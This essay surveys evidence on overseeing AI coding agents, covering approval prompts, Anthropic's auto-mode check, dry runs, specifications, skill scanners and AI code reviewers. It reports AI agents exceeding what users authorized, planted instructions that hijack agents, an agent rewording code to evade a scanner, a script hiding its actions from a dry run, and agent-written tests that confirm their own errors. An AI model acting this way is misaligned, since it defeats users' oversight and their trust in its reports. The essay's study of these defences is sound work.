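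Reading the list wasn't enough to understand it. In the survey, 302 people answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 got all three right. This is a serious objection to relying on permission lists, although the marking was strict. Just over half of the answers included at least one correct choice, and some mistakes came from the wording. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. People would probably find "This script can email anyone in your address book" easier to judge than Android's "full Internet access".

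Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when they had canceled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect other users by writing reviews. The shop owner has no such reviews to rely on, because nobody else uses her script.

### One dangerous command among many

A person working with an agent may see far more prompts than a phone or browser user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. They approve 97% of them. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a 97.1% approval rate over a week of use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

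A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 98% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had to show them commands they should have refused.

The study hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study was measuring.

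Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a language model evaluates an action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
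| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could have stopped a command, the testers and the check together would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the check alone.

The testers rarely caught the commands that the check missed. They refused 15% of the commands the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The commands that got past the check were probably also harder for people to catch.

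Suppose 5% of commands are dangerous and people never refuse a harmless one. Using these detection rates in the earlier formula for the probability that an approved change is faulty, a person's approval lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 4.35%. The check's approval would lower it to about 0.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Assuming that people never refuse a harmless command is also generous. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If a tired reviewer refused 3% of harmless commands and 5% of dangerous ones, 4.9% of the commands she approved would still be dangerous, so her approval would be almost no evidence that a command was safe.

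### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic doesn't give the check's false alarm rate for the experiment. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives one for an earlier version of the check, which works in two stages. A fast first stage errs toward blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of the harmless ones, leaving a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Anthropic measured these rates on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

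The same article also reports a weaker result, in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. At that miss rate and a 5% base rate, about 0.9% of the actions it approved would be dangerous. That is still far better than the testers' result, but 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the check missed most of the actions that exceeded the user's permission.

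In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows best what she meant, so if she is attentive she could catch some of these mistakes. The experiment didn't test this well, because its dangerous commands didn't come from misunderstood requests.

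Anthropic also designed the check to guard against a problem similar to automation bias. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a wrong decision. The shop owner, however, has to rely on those explanations.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to justify making the check the default, and it reports that business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more code changes. According to *Running auto mode in production*, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Anthropic published enough of them for readers to calculate how little the testers' successes overlapped with the check's, but an outside group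 should repeat the experiment.

The testers probably did worse in this artificial setting than they would have at their own computers. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through browser warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did so. Anthropic's testers had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably have assumed that the vendor had made the environment safe. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

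Higher stakes would have to change people's behavior a great deal to change the conclusion. If people at their own computers refused twice as many dangerous commands and still refused no harmless ones, 3.7% of the commands they approved would be dangerous, instead of 4.35%.

The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they may have made up more of the late group, and the comparison would partly be between careful and careless people. Habituation is still the most likely explanation, since the students in the phone experiment also got worse over time, but growing trust in the agent would produce a similar decline.

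Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people working on riskier projects may have preferred manual approval.

The testers also judged single commands, while the shop owner has to judge code that her agent saves and reuses. She would see prompts about new skills much less often than a developer sees prompts about commands, so she might pay more attention to them. But even full attention wouldn't be enough for her to find a fault in her script. A dangerous command can be visible in one line, and the testers still mostly missed something that should have been obvious to a professional.

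### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, argues that this contrast makes the 97% approval rate for prompts meaningful, because the same people who click through prompts do push back on plans.

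This might mean that people pay attention when an agent asks fewer, larger questions. The user sees a plan before the work begins, while she is still thinking about what she wants. It's also in ordinary language, so the shop owner could notice that adding up bills "by date received" would leave out some bills due this week.

But the two rates measure different things. People often reject a plan because they want a better one, even when nothing in it is dangerous. The developers in the SWE-chat logs pushed back in an even larger share of turns, so a 39% rejection rate for plans may just be the normal rate of revision. A single command has much less to revise. And if plans are faulty more often than commands, equally careful people would reject more of them.

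An experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, cited by Vance and colleagues, gives better evidence for asking for approval less often. When a message appeared more frequently, the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it fell to a third. Researchers could test whether plans restore attention by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in an individual prompt for others, then comparing how many in each group refused it. They would also need to count how many sound plans people rejected.

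Combining questions has a drawback too. If the owner approved changes in weekly batches, she would see fewer prompts, but each would give her more to read, and long reviews have their own problems. A plan describes only what the agent intends to do, so the agent can still write a script with a bug in it after she approves a good plan.

Asking the shop owner one plain-language question about each new skill is probably better than asking them to approve every command the agent runs while writing the skill.

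### Automatic approval as the default

Many developers had stopped answering prompts before Anthropic changed the default, so the check didn't replace any review they were doing. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. At Amazon, Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of Kiro sessions began with every tool trusted.

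Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that auto mode, which replaces most prompts with the check, had become the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Vonk had chosen auto mode himself in June, but he pointed out that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. OpenClaw removed its own "redundant" prompts about skills two weeks later.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests to click "OK" don't make people safer. But he noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. In tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded with auto mode on. Even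 with approvals off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, so most of the protection in those tests came from the models themselves.

Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. The instructions in a software package might tell the agent to use a second package to download files needed for its tests, and that second package would secretly steal data. The command would look routine, so the check wouldn't flag it, and a person probably wouldn't either. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

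In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. This change matters more than the August one to people like the shop owner, because many users of those apps don't write software. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published cover only Claude Code. By early December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode was the default on all plans for current versions of Claude Code in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Amazon has been more cautious with Kiro, where a similar feature launched in November and is off by default.

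Users still get some prompts. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In Amazon's internal use of Kiro's new feature, the automatic reviewer examined about 30% of actions and passed about 2% of those to the user, or roughly one in 170 of all actions. Prompts this rare should be harder to get used to, and they are more likely to concern something important. But automation bias could become a bigger problem, because a user may assume the check would already have stopped anything dangerous. Neither company has published data on how carefully people answer the remaining prompts.

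## Reviewing what the code does instead of the code

An approval prompt has to show the user something she can judge, however rarely it appears. The shop owner can tell whether a particular bill belongs in this week's summary. Several methods use that knowledge by showing her what the script does with real cases, or by stating in a readable form what it must always do.

The simplest method is to run the code and check the result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorts scientists' accounts of how they checked AI-written code. In 52.8% of accounts, they ran the code to see whether it finished without errors. They inspected the output in 22.5% and compared it with a known result in only 7.5%. A run without errors proves little, since the owner's script can finish even if it adds up the wrong bills. She learns much more if she knows beforehand what the answer should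 be.

### Confirming examples

Programmers test code by giving it an input and comparing the output with the one they expect. Someone who can't program can often supply the expected output, or at least confirm it. The owner might see this question: "A bill arrived on 20 November and is due on 10 December. Should the summary for the week of 7 December include it?" She answers yes or no, and a program checks whether the script's output matches her answer.

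*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a system called TiCoder. A model writes many candidate programs and many possible tests for one request. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, asks the user about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and discards the candidates that conflict with the user's answer. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. The request doesn't specify whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should produce "2, 2" or just "2", but the user can settle this by answering one question.

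If some candidate scripts sorted the owner's bills by arrival date and others by due date, TiCoder's method would produce a question like the one about the November bill, so she wouldn't have to think of the problem herself. But if every candidate sorted by arrival date, the question would never come up, and candidates from the same model may well share a mistake.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 people who each had at least a year's experience programming in Python. In each of three small tasks, participants had to find the correct program among five or say that none was correct. Four of the five were faulty programs by GPT-3.5. Each participant used a different version of the assistant for each task.

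| What the assistant did | Correct judgments | Reported mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| Asked whether two tests were right, then removed programs that disagreed | 84% | 28 |
| Asked for the correct output of two tests, then removed programs that disagreed | 64% | 30 |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported effort, but only the first kind significantly improved the judgments. Part of that improvement must come from participants having fewer wrong choices, because the tests had removed one or two of the four faulty programs. Participants also read and ran the remaining programs before choosing, which the owner couldn't do. The study therefore supports having users confirm tests to narrow down the candidates, but it doesn't show whether a non-programmer would then choose the right one.

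The participants sometimes got the tests wrong. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it. But half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to skip a question.

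Confirming an answer looks easier than supplying one in this comparison, which favors confirming because the suggested answer was right. Nobody knows how many people would have accepted a wrong suggestion, such as 3. In another task, everyone noticed that both suggested answers were wrong.

In a larger simulation on 427 small problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 67% of the time without any questions, 82% after one question, and 84% after five. The simulated user never made a mistake, so real users would gain less. Nearly all the benefit came from the first question, which is encouraging because people quickly tire of prompts.

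### Three invoices and a dry run

In a dry run, a program shows what it would do without doing it. For the invoice script, the owner would see which bills it would count, what it would write in her spreadsheet and whom it would message. A preview of affected records is narrower and lists each row the script would change, with the old and new values. In both cases she decides whether the script would do what she wanted.

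The owner can combine a dry run with examples of her own. Suppose the summary covers 7 to 13 December 2026, and the script counts bills by arrival date. It also has two ordinary bugs: it reads 1.250,00 as 1.25, and it reads 09/12/2026 as 12 September when the supplier means 9 December. She chooses three bills.

| Bill | Arrived | Due date as written | Amount as written | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
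| Electricity | 20 November | 10 December 2026 | €180.00 | Yes |
| Packaging | 8 December | 8 January 2027 | €95.00 | No |
| Foreign supplier | 25 November | 09/12/2026 | €1.250,00 | Yes |

Before running anything, she writes down the total she expects, €1,430. After each dry run she tells the agent which bill or amount is wrong, and the agent corrects the script.

| Dry run | Bills counted | Total | Remaining fault that she can see |
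|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Packaging | €95.00 | Counts bills by arrival date |
| 2 | Electricity | €180.00 | Misreads the foreign supplier's date |
| 3 | Electricity, foreign supplier | €181.25 | Misreads the foreign supplier's amount |
| 4 | Electricity, foreign supplier | €1,430.00 | None |

Each fault hid the next one, so she had to repeat all three examples after every correction. She should also keep the examples and rerun them whenever the agent changes the script.

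These bills are a useful test because they are awkward. Three local bills that arrived and fell due in the same week would have produced the right total every time. She knows her suppliers well enough to choose awkward bills, but she can only test for differences that occur to her.

None of the four runs reveals the security hole, because the three attachments have harmless names. To expose it, she would have to test an attachment whose name points to another folder, and anyone who knew to try that would already know about the danger.

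Checking a few results is also likely to miss faults that occur only under rare conditions. If a fault affects 1% of invoices, three invoices picked at random have about a 3% chance of revealing it, and she would need about 300 for a 95% chance. She can deliberately include a credit note or a bill due on New Year's Eve, but she is unlikely to think of testing for a mail service that returns only the first hundred messages of a search.

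A dry run could expose the planted instruction, because the copy sent to an outside address would appear in the list of messages. But if the script produces its own list, a planted line could omit that copy or stay inactive until the real run. The list would be harder to evade if the system running the script compiled it from the actions the script attempts. Neither kind of list reveals excess access, because a script that could delete all her mail but never tries to looks the same in a dry run as one that can't.

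### Showing the steps in between

The owner can't tell from a wrong total where the mistake is, and two errors can cancel out to produce the right total. She could find such errors more easily in a table that lists each bill with the date and amount as the script read them, and whether the script counted it. In the second dry run, she would see "September 12" beside the foreign supplier's name.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a display of this kind on programmers. Their editor, LEAP, shows the values each line of code produces and updates them as the code changes. All 17 participants used Python at least occasionally. Eight could see the live values, and nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

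One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five AI-written suggestions was correct. Five of the eight participants who saw live values found the problem with ties when they noticed two pairs with the same count partway through the program. Only one person in the other group found it from intermediate values.

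Across this task and one on data analysis, six attempts to judge the suggestions failed, all in the group without live values. Three ended with the participant accepting a faulty program and three with the participant running out of time. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant for either task (p = 0.206). One participant who accepted a faulty program had relied on a comment in the code that wrongly described it as resolving ties alphabetically.

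LEAP's users still see the code, but *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for Excel that hides it. When a model has written a program to fill a new column, ColDeco describes the calculation in plain language and lets the user split it into "helper columns" that show the intermediate results. It also groups the rows by how the program behaves on them and shows one example from each group. For instance, a program that fills in people's initials might leave a blank for anyone without a middle name. The user sees one of those blanks next to a correct example, without scrolling through the whole table, and decides whether each looks right.

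The 24 people who tested ColDeco were spreadsheet users, but 18 were also at least moderately experienced programmers. Participants had up to seven minutes to judge each of four AI-written columns, two of which were wrong in a few rows.

| Column | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (48 attempts) | 43 | 5 |
| Faulty (48 attempts) | 20 | 28 |

This gives a detection rate of 42%, or 63% excluding the 16 attempts that ran out of time. The low rate may also partly reflect that the faulty columns came from the harder tasks. Ferdowsi and colleagues blame the time limit and expect people would do better without it. The study had no group without ColDeco, so it can't show how much the tool helped.

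The helper columns made no measurable difference. Only 2 of the 12 people who had them judged one faulty column correctly, compared with 7 of the 12 who didn't have them, although this could be chance. The error was at the end of a long chain of conditions, and people had to split the column four times to reach it. Participants still rated the helper columns highly, so high ratings are poor evidence that a tool works.

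Some participants found the grouped examples confusing, but the idea seems promising for the shop owner because it shows her unusual bills without requiring her to think of them first. It can only show conditions that already occur in her data, so if no supplier has ever sent a credit note, she won't see how the script handles one.

### Specifications that a user can read

Examples cover particular cases, while a formal specification states what a program must do in every case, precisely enough for a computer to check. A program called a verifier can then try to prove that the code meets the specification for all possible inputs. The user still has to decide whether the specification describes what she wants.

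*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets people write simple specifications by clicking on their own web app. The user picks a button and the parts of the page that should change, to create a rule such as "When I click Apply, the cart total updates." FlowCheck then examines the possible paths through the code and reports whether the rule holds. In one example, the page announces "Discount applied!" but never changes the total. A user who only tried the button would be reassured by the message, but FlowCheck reports that the rule fails.

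FlowCheck caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four small apps and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the AI models they asked to look for bugs, found 26. However, every planted fault broke a rule the researchers had already written, so the result shows that the checker works once somebody has stated the right rule. The evaluation included no ordinary users, so it doesn't show whether they would state the right rules. When Vir and colleagues collected 23 failures from AI-built apps, their rules could fully express only 11 of them.

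FlowCheck also checks where a value comes from but not how the program calculates it. If it worked on the invoice script, a rule that the total must depend on due dates could reveal that the script uses arrival dates instead. But a script that misreads 1.250,00 as 1.25 would still satisfy that rule.

Other systems write the specification for the user. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) presents Astrogator, which checks code for setting up computers. It turns a request into a formal statement worded much like ordinary English, and the user accepts or rejects the statement before Astrogator checks the code against it. *PAT-Agent* (2025) reports a study in which people used an AI tool to build formal models of systems from plain-language descriptions. They succeeded whether or not they already knew the modeling language, which 30% of them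 did. Without the tool, people with no background in formal methods struggled. So beginners can produce a formal description with help, but noticing that a description is wrong may be harder.

A specification can be wrong even if the proof is valid. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. They collected 182 cases in the language Dafny where the specification didn't match the request, and the verifier passed all 182. Experts can overlook such gaps too. In an example Lahiri describes, expert reviewers had rated a specification for finding shared elements as strong, although an empty list would always satisfy it.

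The shop owner could easily make the same mistake. "Every bill in the summary is due this week" sounds right, but it is also true of an empty summary. She also needs "Every bill due this week is in the summary." Omissions like this were the errors that readers of explanations and spreadsheets were worst at noticing.

Amster and colleagues' tool has one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request, so it can't just repeat the request. Another model then compares the two texts. On the Dafny cases, this comparison caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the sound specifications. An owner could read the same translation herself. She would still have the final say because, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, only the user knows what she meant.

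### When the agent also writes the tests

Most users will leave the tests to the agent. If the agent wrongly bases the summary on arrival date, it will also write a test confirming that a bill that arrived on Tuesday is included, and the test will pass despite the misunderstanding. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests written along with the code aren't independent evidence, because the user must also check whether the tests match her intentions.

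Experienced programmers don't always make that check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, partly because the code was hard to review. The owner, who knows less about programming, would find the code even harder to review.

A sensible compromise would be for the agent to suggest situations and the owner to provide the answers. The agent may think of credit notes when she doesn't, and she knows how her shop handles them. Where possible, she should take the answers from a week she has already added up by hand. That way the script can't influence her answer, and she doesn't have to work out an unfamiliar case on the spot, as the TiCoder participants did when half of them wrote 3.

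### A healthcare platform and its hidden failures

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an attempt at this kind of oversight on a much larger system, a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and other work for a healthcare practice. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

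The operator described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. Once the agents had written and checked the code, she tried it in staging, a private copy of the platform, and nothing went live without her approval. This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. The clearest failures were in things she couldn't see:

- Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
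- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 40 of 100 checks had never run and the other 60 had passed, a report like this would have shown 100%.
- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

In each case the operator relied on software for information about other software. The owner would be in the same position if her agent wrote a nightly backup script that reported "Backup complete." She could check the backup herself by restoring a file from it and opening the file.

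The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she had the original fault recreated and confirmed that the test then failed. The owner could do the same by running her three bills through the old, faulty script. If they pass there too, her test doesn't detect the fault.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with public security and health privacy standards that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, which is respectable for an operator without training but doesn't show that the platform was secure. The study covers one person and one system, and we can't tell from it whether her methods reduced the number of faults.

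### Choosing when to ask

An owner who had to make test bills, read a specification and restore a backup for every small change would soon stop doing any of it. Wang and colleagues want agents to pause when a step involves a real choice or commitment, and to present evidence in a form that suits the task, such as a visual preview or an interactive summary. They think programmers' tests don't suit many non-technical users. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the advice is reasonable. A list of old and new names would be enough to check a script that renames photographs, while the invoice script needs test bills and a list of recipients.

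Programmers also seem to want fewer, better-timed questions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 engineers who used coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study in which 81% of 48 participants preferred intermediate checkpoints over a single confirmation at the end.

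Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask the user before acting. It scores each proposed action on features such as its size, its effect on security and how the user has responded to similar actions. Depending on the score, it proceeds silently, proceeds and mentions the action in a summary, or stops to ask. Users can also set fixed rules that the learned scores can't override.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with simulated users on 11 changes. For a cautious user, a language model judged that four of the changes required asking the user. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. For a permissive user, no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four. The test was a single run with no real users, so it mainly illustrates the trade-off between missed questions and unnecessary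 ones.

An agent that learns from approvals could be dangerous for a user who approves out of habit. It would take each careless click as evidence that she trusts that type of change, and so ask her less and less. Hedwig does record how carefully people review changes, which might limit the problem, but a fixed rule seems safer for someone like the shop owner. The agent could always ask before it saves something for later use or sends data to a new address, no matter how often she has said yes.

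The healthcare operator's process had a similar rule. At the end of a session, her agents could propose lessons for future work, but they kept only the ones she approved. Under OpenClaw's November defaults, the agent saves such lessons first, and the user can undo them later.

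## Having other people or programs review the code

The shop owner's three bills can show her whether the script adds up the right amounts, but they won't reveal the unsafe file names. Finding that fault requires reading the code, which a program with fixed rules, a second AI model or a human programmer could do.

### Scanners with fixed rules

A rule-based scanner compares the text of a skill's files with a list of patterns, such as a password in the code or a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. It lists any matches, usually with a severity for each. It is fast and inexpensive to run, but it doesn't take the script's purpose into account.

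OpenClaw scans a learned skill whenever the agent saves or changes it. If the scanner reports a critical finding, OpenClaw refuses to save the change and identifies the file, the line and the rule. This protects the owner without asking her anything. But the agent can then edit the line and try again, and it might reword the code until it no longer matches the rule but still does the same thing.

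Scanners differ greatly in how much they catch. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six of them on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. One was the rule set used by ClawHub, the public collection where people share skills for OpenClaw. Some of the others combine rules with an AI model or use only a model.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
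|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and the model Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

Every skill that ClawHub's rules blocked was malicious, but passing the rules barely lowered the chance that a skill was malicious. If 5% of all skills were malicious, 4.6% of those that passed would be too. The rules mostly missed attacks because nobody had written a rule for them or because the attacks were in ordinary English. On a set of skills with mainly English attacks, skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5%, and adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%.

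Scanners often raised false alarms because they couldn't determine why a skill needed to do something sensitive. For example, one blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that issued it, which is how the skill logs in. The invoice script has to log in to the owner's mail, so she could easily get a similar false alarm.

These detection rates apply only to deliberate attacks, such as the planted instruction. Yang and colleagues left out risky skills written in good faith, so their results don't show how often a scanner would catch the unsafe file names.

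ClawHub also publishes a report on each skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how three scanners examine the skill, and a model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then uses their results and information about the skill's origin to call it clean, suspicious or malicious. Among 67,453 skills, the scanners rarely agreed. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% had a flag from only one.

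The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which checks files with about 70 antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub called malicious. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that examines instructions and permissions, flagged only 7% of those skills but 75% of the ones ClawHub called suspicious. The verdicts were automatic, so they don't show which scanner was right. Still, a skill that passes one scanner may not have been checked for the problems another looks for.

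Using several scanners can also produce too many warnings. Yang and colleagues found SkillSpector warnings against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills they looked up. A user who sees these warnings on nearly half of skills will probably soon ignore them.

### A second model as reviewer

An AI reviewer receives the change, usually with the request and the surrounding code, and returns comments or a verdict with reasons. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code for human reviewers. Current reviewers are often general-purpose models that can open other files in a project and write and run tests.

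Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three such models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a close comparison with the official fix. The "effort" in the title is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

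| Reviewer | Wrong changes refused | Sound changes refused | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 33% | 6% | 4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 51% | 9% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 49% | 11% | Less than 1 cent |

At high effort, Opus caught 55% of faulty changes and wrongly flagged 6% of correct ones. If 5% of changes were faulty, about 2.5% of those it approved would be, so its review would halve the risk for 12 cents. The owner would do far worse by reading the code herself. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes without any reasoning, and six of those approvals were wrong.

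These faults were probably harder to find than most, because the code had already passed one set of tests. Some may not have been faults. A model compared the 55 changes counted as wrong with the original requests and judged that, for 32 of them, the request didn't require the behavior the stricter test checked for.

Reviewers do worse when they have to identify a particular fault. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 584 changes with known defects. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The original *CR-Bench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers found serious defects more often than minor ones, but tended to miss those that depended on information outside the change. What the owner means by "this week's invoices" is not in the script, so she should give the reviewer her request and her three bills as well.

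A non-expert who asks a model for a more thorough review won't necessarily get a better one. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts, such as those that also ask for explanations and fixes, can make a model criticize correct code more often. Text in the files under review can also mislead the reviewer, so even a confident approval could result from that text.

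### People and models together

Reviews by models and by people often cover different points. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares ChatGPT's reviews with those of human programmers. ChatGPT's reviews included only 10% of the points the humans had made, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. A team that used both would have learned more than from either alone, though someone would have had to weed out the other 60%.

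Developers seem to do a lot of sorting when they use AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions also added more length and complexity to the code than the adopted human ones. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that the rejected suggestions were wrong, because developers may find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. But the shop owner couldn't tell which suggestions were useful.

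The gap is widest for written instructions, which make up half of her skill. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 valid concerns that reviewers had raised about instruction files for agents. They then had Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code review the same changes. Each tool raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. The scoring was strict, since a tool had to make the same point as the earlier reviewer. Some of the models were also older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

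Human reviewers most often commented that something was missing. This made up about a quarter of their comments but only 5% of AI reviewers' comments. People were bad at noticing omissions in explanations and spreadsheets, but these reviewers knew their projects well, and nobody counted the omissions they missed. The owner knows her shop equally well, so she should read the English page herself even if a model reviews the script.

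Adding a person doesn't always help, however. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automatic check caught 89% of them, and human testers added almost nothing to that.

### When two reviewers miss the same things

Suppose an agent makes 100 faulty changes, and two checks each miss 20% of them. The first check lets 20 through. If the second is equally likely to miss any faulty change, it misses 20% of those 20, so 4 get past both. If it misses exactly the same changes as the first, all 20 get past both and the second check has achieved nothing. In general:

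P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A reviewer's overall score doesn't measure how often that reviewer misses faulty changes that an earlier check also missed. If two checks each catch 80 of 100 faulty changes, and the second misses half of the 20 that the first let through, 10 remain.

A second check can also add false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 6% of good changes, and either can block a change, together they wrongly reject up to 12%. The owner could therefore lose more useful tools without catching any more faults.

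Asking the same model again may be close to the least useful way to get a second review. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of their high-effort Opus reviews, and the verdict never changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%, but the result gives little reason to expect a second attempt to help much.

Different models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the models came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were both more accurate. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors were so alike that the 17 were worth fewer than three independent voters. Both results are reasons not to treat a second model's approval as independent evidence,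 though neither concerns code review directly.

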